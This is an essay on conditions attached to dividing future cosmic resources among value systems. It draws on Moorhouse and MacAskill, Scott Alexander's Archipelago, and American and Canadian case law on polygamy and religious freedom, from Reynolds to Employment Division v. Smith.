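# Neutral Laws, Targeted Creeds and Conduct Conditions on Shares of the Future

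## Shares of the future and the conditions attached to them

Humans or their successors may one day control the resources of many star systems and galaxies. People disagree about what those resources should be used for, and some writers on the very long-term future have suggested dividing them among groups with different value systems, meaning sets of ultimate aims, religious or not. Each group would get a share of the future, which is a part of the long-run resources, such as a number of star systems, to use as it likes. That freedom would probably have limits, since few people would agree to a settlement that let their neighbours do anything at all. But a rule of conduct that looks fair can forbid the one thing a group wanted its share for. American courts have dealt with a smaller version of this problem since 1879, when the Supreme Court first ruled on a Mormon's claim that religion excused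 polygamy.

### Why anyone would divide the future

Shares of the future would be unnecessary if everyone were eventually going to agree, but Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that everyone will in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any aim, so this is weak evidence that people's aims are the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare hedonists, who think only pleasure matters for wellbeing, with people who think only satisfied preferences matter. Both groups want people to be healthy. But with far more power over minds and matter, hedonists might create an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, and the other group would see little value in that. Some present agreement also results more from pressure than from persuasion. Their example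 is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government.

They also hold that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. If so, even modest disagreements matter a great deal, because a future that is nearly ideal for one group will lose most of the achievable value by another's standards. They are therefore interested in trade, and think that, on this assumption, a mostly great future is most likely to come from bargains between groups that never come to agree.

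Moorhouse and MacAskill's main illustration is a division of galaxies. Suppose most people hold common-sense views of a good society, on which one flourishing galaxy is nearly as good as things can get. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and can always use more space. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Each group then has a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could happen even if one group were much smaller than the other.

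To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose the majority places 99 of every 100 units of value on the Milky Way and 1 on everything beyond it, while the utilitarians do the reverse. If both regions are split in half, each group gets 50 units. If each group instead takes the region it values more, each gets 99. Other differences would produce similar gains. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions, or one may be attached to our own solar system while another is indifferent to location. Groups can also differ in patience and in how they feel about the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

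The gain from trade shrinks when two groups want the same things for incompatible ends. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia cares about the environment. Bob's outlook is closer to Annie's, but Annie can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia, because no single activity worships both deities. Groups that value every extra galaxy as much as the last, and have very particular uses for it, may also gain little from trade beyond what they could do with their own resources, so the terms on which they hold those resources matter a great deal.

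Those terms might also be settled quickly. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Spain and Portugal negotiated a partition within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, although they had no maps and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. The post warns that powerful groups could fix the terms for the long-run future just as fast during the transition to advanced AI, and that later generations would find the result very hard to undo.

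### Archipelago, a model with few common rules

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes how communities with different values might live side by side under one set of rules, on islands instead of galaxies. Alexander starts from the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Almost nobody is content with a strict reading, in which harm means violence or theft. A loose reading also counts indirect damage, such as weakened trust or morals, and then the old fights start again, because groups that no longer kill their enemies can still try to ban them. An opponent of gay marriage can call it a harm because of disease, and an opponent of religious schools can call them a harm because of the hatred that pupils might learn there.

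Alexander then imagines a wizard who discovers an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any band of like-minded people large enough to found a colony. Conservatives found towns with only wholesome films. Admirers of Ayn Rand found towns with no business regulation, and some dieters found one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff lounge. Each community has a charter and takes in people who agree with it. Over all of them sits a thin common government, UniGov, which enforces a short list of rules:

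- No community may make war on another. Every community pays towards a joint military that stops invaders.
- No community may do serious damage to the others from its own territory. Alexander's case is carbon emissions that warm everybody's climate.
- No community may force its media or its goods on another. A town that has renounced television need not put up with imported sets.
- Anyone may leave. UniGov provides free passage, and it destroys any city that tries to hold someone back.
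- Children get special protection. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must attend a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to move to one.

A tax rule is also meant to stop families from raising children in a town with expensive schools and then moving away before paying for them. Alexander acknowledges that the philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed something similar as a libertarian utopia.

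None of these rules names a creed, but they burden some creeds more than others. A community that thinks outside ideas corrupt the young cannot live entirely by its beliefs while UniGov teaches its children, and Alexander concedes that there is no perfect solution to the problem of children. The rule about damage to others has a different weakness in that it depends on what counts as harm, which was the original problem. Carbon crossing a border is measurable, but people may also mind what happens in a galaxy they will never visit, if they believe its owners are tormenting the minds that live there. The parties to a settlement would dispute whether outsiders are harmed by this or only disapprove of it.

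### How a rule can shut a value system out

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention majority rule as one way the most valuable futures could become unreachable. A majority could ban activities or goods that it does not value much but that a minority values highly.

The danger is that a ban may take nearly everything from the minority while the majority gives up something it hardly wanted. A larger share doesn't protect the minority. If 99 of its 100 units of value depend on the banned activity, it is left with 1, whether it holds ten star systems or ten million. Bargaining would normally prevent this. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority concerned about the welfare of digital beings could pay an indifferent majority to treat them much better, since the majority would ask for little in return. But a majority that can get its way by voting has no reason to bargain.

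Shares could still come with conditions. In the same essay's section on threats, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones, so spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. The authors think it is worth trying hard to prevent this, though they are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that could reliably do so. *Carving up the future* goes further and calls for a shared floor, a set of outcomes that nearly everyone would want to rule out from the start. Its candidates include immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. The post acknowledges that agreement on some of its candidates may be less universal than it looks.

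A settlement would very likely contain bans, and some would be good. Imagine a group, the shrine-builders, whose only aim is to fill star systems with uninhabited shrines.

A conduct condition is a rule that makes holding a share or benefit depend on what the holder does. An example that the shrine-builders can accept is "Any holder that attacks a neighbour forfeits its share."

A creed condition makes holding a share or benefit depend on what the holder believes, teaches or belongs to. "No share for anyone who teaches that the universe exists to hold shrines" would be a creed condition, though its target is at least explicit.

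A disguised exclusion is a conduct condition meant or designed to shut out a value system without naming it. Suppose the delegates to a settlement dislike the shrine-builders and adopt a rule that no holder may put more than a hundredth of its matter into uninhabited structures. The rule mentions no belief and binds everybody, but it lets the shrine-builders use almost none of their share for the only thing they want.

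The last category is awkward because other delegates might have written the same sentence innocently, worried about wasted matter and unaware of the shrine-builders. The rule would ruin the shrine-builders either way. Someone who has to judge it needs a way to find out the delegates' purpose, and a view on whether the shrine-builders deserve relief when that purpose was innocent.

### The Free Exercise Clause and the two levels of review

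American judges have had to do both for religions. The National Constitution Center's *Freedom of Religion Briefing Document* opens with the two religion clauses of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Congress "shall make no law respecting an establishment of religion" (the Establishment Clause) "or prohibiting the free exercise thereof" (the Free Exercise Clause). Courts now apply both clauses to state and local governments as well as to Congress.

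According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the Supreme Court has held that the Free Exercise Clause protects beliefs and also certain physical acts that people do, or refuse to do, to live out their faith. A claimant has to show that the government has burdened this freedom. The burden may be a penalty on a religious practice, direct or indirect pressure to act against one's beliefs, or the refusal of a public benefit to someone solely for being religious. The court then decides how strictly to review the government's reasons, and there are two main levels of review.

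Under rational-basis review, the lenient standard, a court upholds a rule if it is reasonably related to any legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court stated this minimum in *Clark v. Jeter* (1988), a case on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination. CALI's *Nonracial Classifications and Equal Protection Part 2*, part of an online casebook, reprints the passage. The challenger has to prove that the rule fails, and Justia's *Equal Protection Rights Legally Provided by the Constitution* notes that rules generally pass.

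Under strict scrutiny the burden of proof moves to the government, which must show that its rule serves a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means. Justia reports that laws usually fail. *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) shows how. A Maryland school board had stopped letting parents withdraw young children from lessons that used storybooks with LGBTQ characters, partly because the number of withdrawals was disrupting classes. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, ordered the board to allow them for the time being. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the majority pointed out that the district already let pupils out of sex education and some other activities, and so could hardly maintain that opt-outs were unworkable. (Some of Alexander's islands would have a similar complaint about UniGov's compulsory class.)

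The choice between the two levels of scrutiny decides most cases, because one is so easy to pass and the other so hard. *St. Mary's Catholic Parish v. Roy*, a briefing from the National Association of Counties, explains that since *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a law that is neutral towards religion and generally applicable has needed only a rational basis, even if it happens to make some believers' lives harder. Laws that are not neutral or not generally applicable face strict scrutiny. *Mahmoud* is an exception, because the Court applied strict scrutiny without asking whether the school policy was neutral and generally applicable. It relied on a 1972 ruling that had excused Amish parents from sending their children to high school.

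The Supreme Court is still working out how to sort the cases. Colorado pays for children to attend public or private preschools, but only those that offer all families an equal opportunity to enrol, whatever their religion or sexual orientation. This conduct condition on the benefit excludes Catholic preschools that admit only families who support Catholic beliefs. In its order in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), the Court agreed to consider the preschools' questions about when exemptions and official discretion stop a rule from being general, and when excluding religious schools from a benefit calls for a stricter test. It did not take up their request to overrule *Smith*. The justices heard the case on November 3, and CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools in fight over Colorado program* (2026) reported that the preschools seemed likely to win.

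People who had to write or judge conditions on shares of the future could learn from this body of law because, as Alexander notes in passing, religious freedom lets Catholics and Protestants tolerate each other without first settling which of them is right. A judge who may not ask whether a creed is true has to assess a ban on other grounds, such as what lawmakers intended, whom else it binds and how good the reasons for it are. Negotiators who will never agree on ultimate aims would be in much the same position, although they might have no court with power over all of them. Judges have been making these assessments for nearly a century and a half, in disputes where some lawmakers were attacking a creed and some believers wanted to be excused from a fair law.

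## Belief and conduct in the polygamy cases

American judges first adopted the rule that government may restrict what people do but not what they believe. The English philosopher John Locke had developed a more careful version of this idea almost two centuries earlier, in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He worked out which acts of worship a ruler may forbid, using the sacrifice of a calf as his main example.

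### Locke's calf

Locke gave rulers charge of people's lives, liberty and property, and left souls to the churches. In his example, Meliboeus may lawfully kill his own calf at home and burn any part of it, because this injures nobody and damages nobody else's goods. Locke concluded that Meliboeus may sacrifice the calf in a religious meeting for the same reason. But a congregation may not sacrifice infants, because killing infants is unlawful in a private house too.

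Locke then supposed that a cattle disease had destroyed much of the herd and the country needed every calf it had left. The magistrate could then forbid all slaughter, whether for food or for sacrifice. Locke wrote that such a law is "not made about a religious, but a political matter". The same reasoning applies to commands. A magistrate who thinks that washing protects infants from disease may order parents to wash them, but may not order priests to baptise them.

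A judge who uses this method needs to know only whether Meliboeus may kill a calf for food, and nothing about theology. The method also gives lawmakers a reason for restraint, since a ban on slaughter would deprive them of veal too. But that reason applies only when other people want to do the same thing for reasons of their own. If one sect kills calves and everybody else is vegetarian, a ban takes nothing from the others, and they need only name some public good in its support. Locke saw this danger and warned magistrates not to oppress a church "under pretence of public good", but he gave no procedure for detecting one who did.

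Locke also made exceptions that have little to do with his calf example. Essential Scholars (2022), a series of introductions to political thinkers, notes that he defended toleration for all Protestant sects and for Jews and Muslims, but withheld full toleration from Catholics and atheists for reasons other than their doctrine as such. He expected Catholics to serve a foreign ruler and atheists to break their oaths. A person could therefore lose toleration because of what members of their group were expected to do. Idaho treated Mormon voters in much the same way two centuries later.

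### *Reynolds* and the duty to marry

In 1862 Congress made bigamy a crime in the federal territories, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $500 fine. George Reynolds, a prominent Mormon in Utah Territory, let his second marriage become a test case. At trial he proved that he belonged to the Mormon Church and that it taught its men a duty to practise polygamy, "circumstances permitting". He asked the judge to tell the jury to acquit him if he had married again because he believed it was his religious duty. The judge refused, the jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim to religious freedom in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879).

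The Constitution protects the free exercise of religion without defining religion, so Chief Justice Morrison Waite looked for the meaning in the history of Virginia. In 1784 its legislature had considered a bill to support teachers of the Christian religion. James Madison wrote a protest, and the legislature dropped the bill and passed Thomas Jefferson's statute for religious freedom instead. In the preamble, Jefferson called it "a dangerous fallacy" to let officials restrain people from professing or spreading principles merely because they seem to have a bad tendency. He wrote that officials should wait until principles "break out into overt acts against peace and good order." Waite also quoted Jefferson's 1802 letter to a group of Baptists, which Jefferson wrote in the belief that the powers of government "reach actions only, and not opinions." From this Waite concluded that Congress had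 no power over "mere opinion" but could forbid actions that violated social duties or undermined good order.

Waite then had to show that polygamy was an action of that kind. English law had long punished it, at one time with death. Virginia had already passed Jefferson's statute, and its convention had just asked for a federal guarantee of free exercise, when it re-enacted the English law in December 1788, including the death penalty. Waite found it impossible to believe that the guarantee was meant to protect polygamy. This is probably his best argument, but it is about what one generation of lawmakers intended, and a whole generation can dislike a practice that harms no one.

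Waite's argument from harm is much weaker. He cited the jurist Francis Lieber for the claim that polygamy leads to patriarchal rule, which in a large community holds the people in "stationary despotism", and that monogamy prevents this. He gave no evidence from Utah for any of it. Elsewhere he wrote that polygamy had been "odious" to northern and western Europeans and, before the Mormons, almost exclusively a practice of Asian and African peoples, which suggests that he was partly relying on distaste.

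The last step was about exemptions, which let some people depart from a rule that binds the rest. If Reynolds went free because of his belief, a man who took a second wife without that belief would go to prison for the same act. Waite asked whether a government would be powerless to stop a human sacrifice that somebody thought God required, or a widow who felt bound to burn herself on her husband's funeral pyre. Excusing Reynolds, he warned, would let every citizen "become a law unto himself". The Court repeated that warning in *Employment Division v. Smith* in 1990.

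These examples show that some religious acts may be crimes, which Locke had already granted, but not that plural marriage is one of them. A human sacrifice kills somebody who may not have agreed to it, while the widow in Waite's example harms mainly herself, so banning them requires different justifications. A second marriage among willing adults is not much like either. Some plural marriages may well have involved coercion or deceit, but Waite's argument did not depend on whether Reynolds's had.

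Waite's line between belief and conduct gives little protection when a creed commands the conduct. A Mormon man was free to believe that God required plural marriage but could be imprisoned for practicing it. Ten years after *Reynolds*, lawyers for a Mormon voter argued to the Court that religious liberty must include conduct that expresses a person's relation to God, as long as it does not disturb peace and good order. That is at least as natural a reading of Jefferson's preamble as Waite's, and it gives more weight to the word "exercise". Locke had gone further on rites. He thought that a magistrate who forbade a church's established rites would destroy the church, since it existed to worship in its own way.

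The cap on uninhabited structures would likewise leave the shrine-builders' beliefs intact. They could still teach that the universe needs shrines and write this into their charter, but the rule would let them build only a few on their planets. Freedom to believe would probably not satisfy them, since they could hold their beliefs without a share.

The Mormons were not quite in that position, because their duty to practise polygamy applied only when circumstances permitted, most of them never did so, and their church has survived without it. A judge who wanted to protect conduct that a creed commands would have to find out how much the command mattered to the creed, and believers may disagree about that.

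The distinction between belief and conduct was weak, but a government that kept to it, and to the preamble Waite had quoted with approval, could not have punished people for spreading the doctrine of polygamy or for belonging to a church that taught it. By 1890 Congress and Idaho Territory had done both, with the Supreme Court's approval.

### From a crime to a voters' oath

The next law, the Edmunds Act of 1882, still aimed mostly at acts. It made it an offence for a man to live with more than one woman, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a second wedding (B. H. Roberts Foundation, *Text of the 1882 Edmunds Act*). The penalty was up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $300, or both. Polygamists, and men and women who lived in such households, also lost the right to vote or hold public office in the territories, even without a conviction.

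The Act created a five-member board to run Utah's elections and forbade it to turn away an otherwise eligible voter because of any opinion about polygamy. In a polygamy trial, however, a juror could lose his seat for believing it right for a man to have more than one wife, and a juror who refused to say whether he believed this was also removed. The rule had an obvious practical reason, since jurors who thought the defendant had done right might never convict. But it meant that Mormons who had married once, or not at all, could lose their place on a jury for a belief.

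The Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887 reached many more people. The Washington County Historical Society's *Text of the Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887* shows who lost what:

- Children born outside a lawful marriage, which included later children of plural wives, lost the right to inherit from their fathers. They suffered for their parents' acts. Congress spared children born within a year of the Act and those it had made legitimate in 1882.
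- Every woman in Utah lost the vote, whether or not she was a Mormon or had anything to do with polygamy. Utah's women had been voting since 1870, according to the Church History Library's *Research Guide*.
- The church lost its legal existence as a corporation and faced the loss of most of its property, apart from places of worship, parsonages and burial grounds.
- A company called the Perpetual Emigrating Fund was dissolved too, and its surplus assets were to go to schools. Congress also forbade Utah's legislature to pass any law for bringing people into the territory.
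- Men who wanted to vote, serve on a jury or hold office had to swear to obey the polygamy laws and not to "counsel or advise" anyone to break them. A man who would not make that promise about his future speech lost all three.

The Edmunds-Tucker Act's oath did not mention church membership, so a Mormon willing to keep quiet about plural marriage could still take it. The president let the Act become law without signing it, according to the society's *Edmunds-Tucker Act of 1887*, and Congress did not repeal it until 1978.

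Idaho went further than Congress had. The voters' oath in *Davis v. Beason* (1890) required a man to swear that he was not a polygamist, that he would not teach or encourage polygamy, and that he belonged to no organisation that taught it as a duty of membership or practised it as a doctrinal rite. In this report's terms, the last two parts were creed conditions on the vote. The indictment did not accuse Samuel Davis of polygamy. A jury convicted him of conspiring with others to register by taking the oath when, as members of the Mormon Church, they could not truthfully do so. He was sentenced to a $500 fine, or up to 250 days in jail if he did not pay.

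His lawyers pointed out that no law made it a crime to belong to the church. They also noted that the oath covered organisations that encouraged crime as a duty of membership or practised polygamy as a rite, so members of a gang that existed purely for murder, theft and arson would keep their votes unless the gang gave its crimes some such religious character. They inferred that the aim was to exclude only Mormons. Their reading fits the oath better than it fits the accompanying section on who could vote, which also covered groups that encouraged crime "otherwise" than as a rite. Still, the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Davis v. Beason* also describes the law as directed at Mormons.

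Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, upheld the oath. He reasoned that polygamy was a crime and that advising people to commit a crime helps to bring it about, so a legislature may punish the advice as well. A legislature may also keep people from using their votes to defeat the criminal law, so it may deny the vote to members of an order that gives such advice. Field dismissed the religious objection, writing that to call the advocacy of polygamy a tenet of religion was "to offend the common sense of mankind."

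By the end of this chain, a bachelor who has never spoken about polygamy has lost his vote. Field obscured this by describing the law as excluding convicts and people who "advocate a practical resistance to the laws", though many ordinary members were neither. He quoted *Reynolds* at length, including its examples of human sacrifice and a widow burning herself, but left out Jefferson's warning against restraining the spread of principles. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the Supreme Court declared that *Davis* was no longer good law to the extent that it let a state deny the vote for advocacy.

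### The church's property, the Manifesto and statehood

Three and a half months after *Davis*, in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1890), the Court voted six to three to uphold the dissolution of the church and the seizure of its property. A court-appointed receiver had taken charge of land, company shares, 30,158 sheep and over $237,000 in cash. Members who claimed to represent more than 100,000 people sued to recover the property. They valued it at about $750,000, excluding the temple block in Salt Lake City, which the territorial court had left to the church for worship. The territorial court had also found that no more than 20 percent of the marriageable members practised polygamy, so the other members lost their common property because of their church's teaching and the conduct of some fellow members.

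Most of Justice Joseph Bradley's legal argument seems unrelated to religion. He reasoned that Congress could repeal any law of a territory, including the one that had made the church a corporation. When a charity dissolves, nobody owns its property, so the government steps in as guardian and applies the money to a similar but lawful purpose, such as local schools. Religion enters the argument in his explanation of why the old purpose was unlawful, which was that the church used its funds to promote and spread polygamy. He was unusually open in his hostility to the creed. He called polygamy a "nefarious doctrine", the church's missionary work "a blot on our civilization", and the whole enterprise contrary to the spirit of Christianity. He also compared the Mormons' plea of conscience to that of the Thugs, a group in India whom he described as believing in a right of assassination.

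Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, and Field, who had written *Davis*, joined him. Fuller agreed that Congress could stamp out polygamy with criminal laws, but denied that it could use that power as a cover for confiscating the property of people or corporations because they might have been guilty of crimes. He objected more on the grounds of Congress's limited powers than of religious freedom, but his position would have confined the penalty to the people who had committed the offence.

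Locke had imagined a similar case, in which a few destitute Christians arrive in a pagan country and its people give them food and homes. The two groups live together on equal terms while the Christians are weak. Once the ruler becomes a Christian and the newcomers are the strongest party, they break every agreement, and the pagans must convert or lose their ancestral lands. Unlike Locke's pagans, the Mormons had broken a law, but the story is still a useful warning for anyone who holds a share of the future on terms that a stronger party can revise.

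In September 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced in a declaration known as the Manifesto that he would submit to the laws against plural marriage, now that the Supreme Court had upheld them, and would urge members to do the same. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite this as a case of conformity under pressure, writing that Woodruff "conveniently experienced divine revelation" against plural marriage. They note that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and argue that pressure to conform outwardly often changes what people believe, at least eventually.

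The timing and wording of the Manifesto leave little doubt about the pressure behind it. It is less certain how much of the later change in belief this pressure explains, since Mormon opinion might have moved anyway as Utah became less isolated. Some believers never accepted the change, and fundamentalist groups still practise plural marriage. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, though, there is a gap in one of Locke's arguments. Locke thought it useless to force people into a church, because only sincere faith could save them and force cannot produce it. That may be true of one adult, but that adult's great-grandchildren may sincerely hold the belief that the government wanted. A conduct ban can therefore end a value system without banning it, and the agreement that follows is little evidence of which side was right.

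Utah also wanted to become a state, but according to Mormonr, Congress would not admit it while Mormons practised polygamy. The 1894 law that finally allowed Utah to apply required a constitution that guaranteed "perfect toleration of religious sentiment" and prohibited plural marriage forever. Utah could not later drop the ban without the consent of the United States. Congress had made statehood, a very large benefit, conditional on conduct rather than belief, and the condition bound people who had not yet been born.

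Some of the earlier losses were reversed. In October 1893, Congress passed a resolution on the use of the seized property. The Court put it into effect in *United States v. Mormon Church* (1893), and the church recovered what remained. Women in Utah regained the vote with statehood in 1896. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* describes the Edmunds-Tucker Act as a law that people today regard as a violation of the First Amendment, which suggests that it would not survive a challenge now.

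### Canada puts the harm on trial

Canada made polygamy a crime in 1890 as well. More than a century later, British Columbia tried and failed to prosecute the leaders of two factions of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, one of the groups that had kept plural marriage. As Religion Clause's *Trial Court Upholds Most of Canada's Anti-Polygamy Law* (2011) explains, the province's attorney general then asked a court whether the ban was constitutional, using a proceeding called a reference, which needs no defendant.

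The province's argument was very different from Waite's. Its attorney general accepted that the ban would fail under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms if polygamy did no harm. The challengers replied that the case was really about the state intruding on people's freedom to practise their religion and choose their families. Chief Justice Robert Bauman of the Supreme Court of British Columbia heard evidence and argument between November 2010 and April 2011. He wrote in *Reference re: Section 293* (2011) that he had the most comprehensive judicial record on polygamy ever produced.

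Bauman sided with the province. He found that women in polygamous relationships have higher rates of domestic violence, sexual abuse and depression than women in monogamous ones, and that they live shorter lives, do worse economically and are more likely to die in childbirth. He also found risks to children and society, and considered whether polygamy leaves a pool of unmarried, low-status men.

The Muslim Observer's *British Columbia Supreme Court Rules Against Polygamy* quotes Bauman as accepting that the ban violated some people's religious liberty in a way that was "non-trivial and not insubstantial". Under Canadian law, the government can try to justify such a violation, and he decided that it had succeeded. In his view the ban served a serious purpose and, in words reported by NEWS1130's *BC Supreme Court upholds Canada's ban on polygamy* (2011), was "carefully tailored so that rights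 are impaired no more than necessary." His one exception was that the ban went too far in applying to children between 12 and 17, some of whom would be people it should protect.

This is a clear improvement on *Reynolds*, because the government had to produce evidence, the other side could challenge it, and part of the law failed. The ruling still favoured the government in two ways. Bauman required a "reasoned apprehension of harm", which is less than proof that the ban prevents harm. He also listed "the institution of monogamous marriage" among the things polygamy might harm. Violence against a wife is an injury on almost any moral view, but a threat to monogamy as an institution mainly injures people who think everyone should be monogamous. Delegates who disliked the shrine-builders could likewise describe each new shrine as a harm to the institution of inhabited planets.

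The comparisons also may not isolate the effect of polygamy. Women in polygamous families may be worse off because of polygamy, because their communities are poor or isolated, or because they cannot call the police without exposing their own families to prosecution. In the last case, the ban would be causing some of the harm that people cite to defend it.

The article *Beyond Bountiful*, named after the fundamentalist settlement at the centre of the case, objects that the ban has historically been used "to preserve racial boundaries and promote white supremacy". It also warns that the ruling will affect other minorities, such as Muslims, and that women in all these communities disagree about how polygamy relates to harm and equality. These objections do not refute Bauman's findings about violence or childbirth, but they are a reason to check whether the same government is as worried about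 those harms elsewhere.

### Utah narrows its law

Kody Brown, who lived with four wives, brought Utah's own bigamy statute back to court. The statute covered married people who lived with another partner as well as those who claimed a second legal marriage. In December 2013 federal judge Clark Waddoups struck down the part about living together. Courthouse News reported that he left the rest in force, so Utah could still punish people who claimed more than one legal marriage.

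The Browns' victory did not survive appeal. The county prosecutor had closed the file on the family in 2012 and adopted a policy of prosecuting bigamy only where there was deception or some other crime, such as abuse. According to Justia's *Brown v. Buhman* (2016), the federal appeals court held that the case had been moot ever since, because the Browns no longer faced a real threat of prosecution, and that Waddoups should have dismissed it. The court therefore never decided whether the cohabitation ban was constitutional.

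The legislature changed the law anyway in 2020. Bigamy among consenting adults, which had been a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, became an infraction, roughly on the level of a traffic offence. It remained a felony when it involved threats, fraud or coercion, or was committed along with serious crimes such as child abuse. Deidre Henderson, the state senator who sponsored the change, argued that fear of prosecution had kept victims from seeking help. Utah in effect moved most of the punishment from plural marriage itself to the harms that accompanied it, but plural marriage remained unlawful.

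### Whether evidence can clear a hostile ban

Suppose a legislature bans a practice because it despises the people who engage in it, and researchers later find that the practice causes serious harm. One view is that the ban's origin no longer matters, because striking it down would leave victims unprotected until a better-motivated legislature passed the same words again. On this view, Justice Bradley's bigotry is no reason to remove protection from a child whom an adult has forced into marriage.

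The opposite view is that a government should not be able to keep a law by finding a better reason for it afterwards. Courts have disagreed about this in cases on Sunday closing laws, which were originally meant to make people keep the Christian Sabbath. The US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's law in 1961 because it now gave everyone a common day of rest. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the Canadian law in 1985, holding that a law's purpose does not change over time.

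I think the first view is right about the conduct but overstates how much of the old law can be justified. Hostile lawmakers tend to write broadly, and they choose which harms get studied, so the later evidence usually supports narrower laws than the ones they passed. Evidence that polygamy endangers women could never have justified taking the vote from every woman in Utah. Nor could it justify Davis's conviction, since he had not married anyone in breach of the law. The evidence strongly supports punishing forced and underage marriages, whoever arranges them, but it gives much less support to imprisoning five adults who say they are content, particularly if the threat of prison makes it harder for a sixth who needs help to ask for it.

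## The neutral-law rule of Employment Division v. Smith and its critics

In the polygamy cases, the Supreme Court never required the government to show that it needed to punish the particular believer in each case. The Court began to require something like this in 1963, at least formally, and stopped requiring it for most laws in 1990. Judges and scholars have argued about the 1990 change ever since.

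### The test the Court gave up

Adell Sherbert, a South Carolina textile worker, was a Seventh-day Adventist whose employer fired her for refusing to work on Saturday, her Sabbath. She could find no other job that left her Saturdays free, and the state denied her unemployment benefits because she had turned down suitable work "without good cause". In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for her. Justice William Brennan reasoned that making her choose between her religion and her benefits burdened her religion in the same way as a fine for Saturday worship, so the state needed a compelling interest. The state's lawyers suggested that people might fake religious objections, but they had no proof. Brennan added that they would also have had to show that no other kind of rule could stop the fraud.

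South Carolina protected people who kept Sunday as their Sabbath. If the state let textile plants open on Sundays in a national emergency, workers with conscientious objections could refuse to work that day without losing seniority. Brennan thought this made Sherbert's treatment worse.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. South Carolina's courts refused benefits to anyone who was unavailable for work for personal reasons, however pressing, so in his view the state had treated Sherbert like everyone else. The ruling would require the state to pay religious people for behaviour that disqualified others. Harlan thought that South Carolina could make an exception for Sherbert, but that the Constitution did not require one. The Court adopted much the same position in Smith 27 years later.

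The high point of the older approach was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder and two other Amish parents kept their 14- and 15-year-old children out of school after eighth grade because they believed high school would endanger their families' salvation, and a county court fined each parent $5. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that only "interests of the highest order" could outweigh a legitimate claim to free exercise, and that even a rule that looked neutral could violate the Constitution if it unduly burdened religion. He agreed that a state needs citizens who can vote intelligently and support themselves. But the Amish had managed both for over 200 years, and he saw little evidence that one or two more years of school would help.

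Burger admired the Amish, whom he called productive and "very law-abiding", and a less respectable sect might have lost on the same facts. A secular group would have lost. Burger wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern values as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, their choice would have been "philosophical and personal, rather than religious" and the religion clauses would not have protected it. The shrine-builders could therefore have relied on *Yoder* only if a court accepted that building shrines was a religion.

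In principle, *Sherbert* and *Yoder* subjected any law that burdened religion to strict scrutiny, but believers rarely won under that test. Michael McConnell, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out in *Free Exercise Revisionism and the Smith Decision* (1990) that after *Yoder* the Supreme Court rejected every request for an exemption except those about unemployment benefits. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), for example, it made an Amish employer pay Social Security taxes, reasoning that the tax system could not function if churches could challenge how the government spent the money. McConnell called the test "a Potemkin doctrine", although he noted that lower courts and legislatures took it more seriously than the justices did.

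### The peyote case

Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon. They belonged to the Native American Church, whose members eat peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, as a sacrament. Their employer fired them for eating it at a ceremony, and Oregon refused them unemployment benefits because they had lost their jobs through "misconduct". The case resembled *Sherbert*, and the state's courts sided with them. But possessing peyote was a felony in Oregon, with no exception for worship, and the Supreme Court decided that their right to benefits depended on whether the state could punish using peyote in worship as a crime.

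In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that a believer must obey a neutral, generally applicable law like anybody else. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, reasoned that if such a law makes worship harder or even impossible, the burden is incidental. In such a case, the government need not show the compelling interest that the older test required. Believers kept a narrower protection, because a government still may not ban an act just for people who do it for religious reasons. It could not, for instance, forbid casting statues for worship or bowing before a golden calf.

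Scalia distinguished the earlier cases instead of openly overruling them. He described *Yoder* as a "hybrid" case that combined free exercise with the right of parents to direct their children's education. He explained *Sherbert* by pointing to the words "good cause" in the benefits law, which already had officials judging people's individual reasons for turning down work. A state that considers such reasons needs a compelling interest to refuse to consider religious ones. He wrote that a criminal ban on a drug involves no such assessment.

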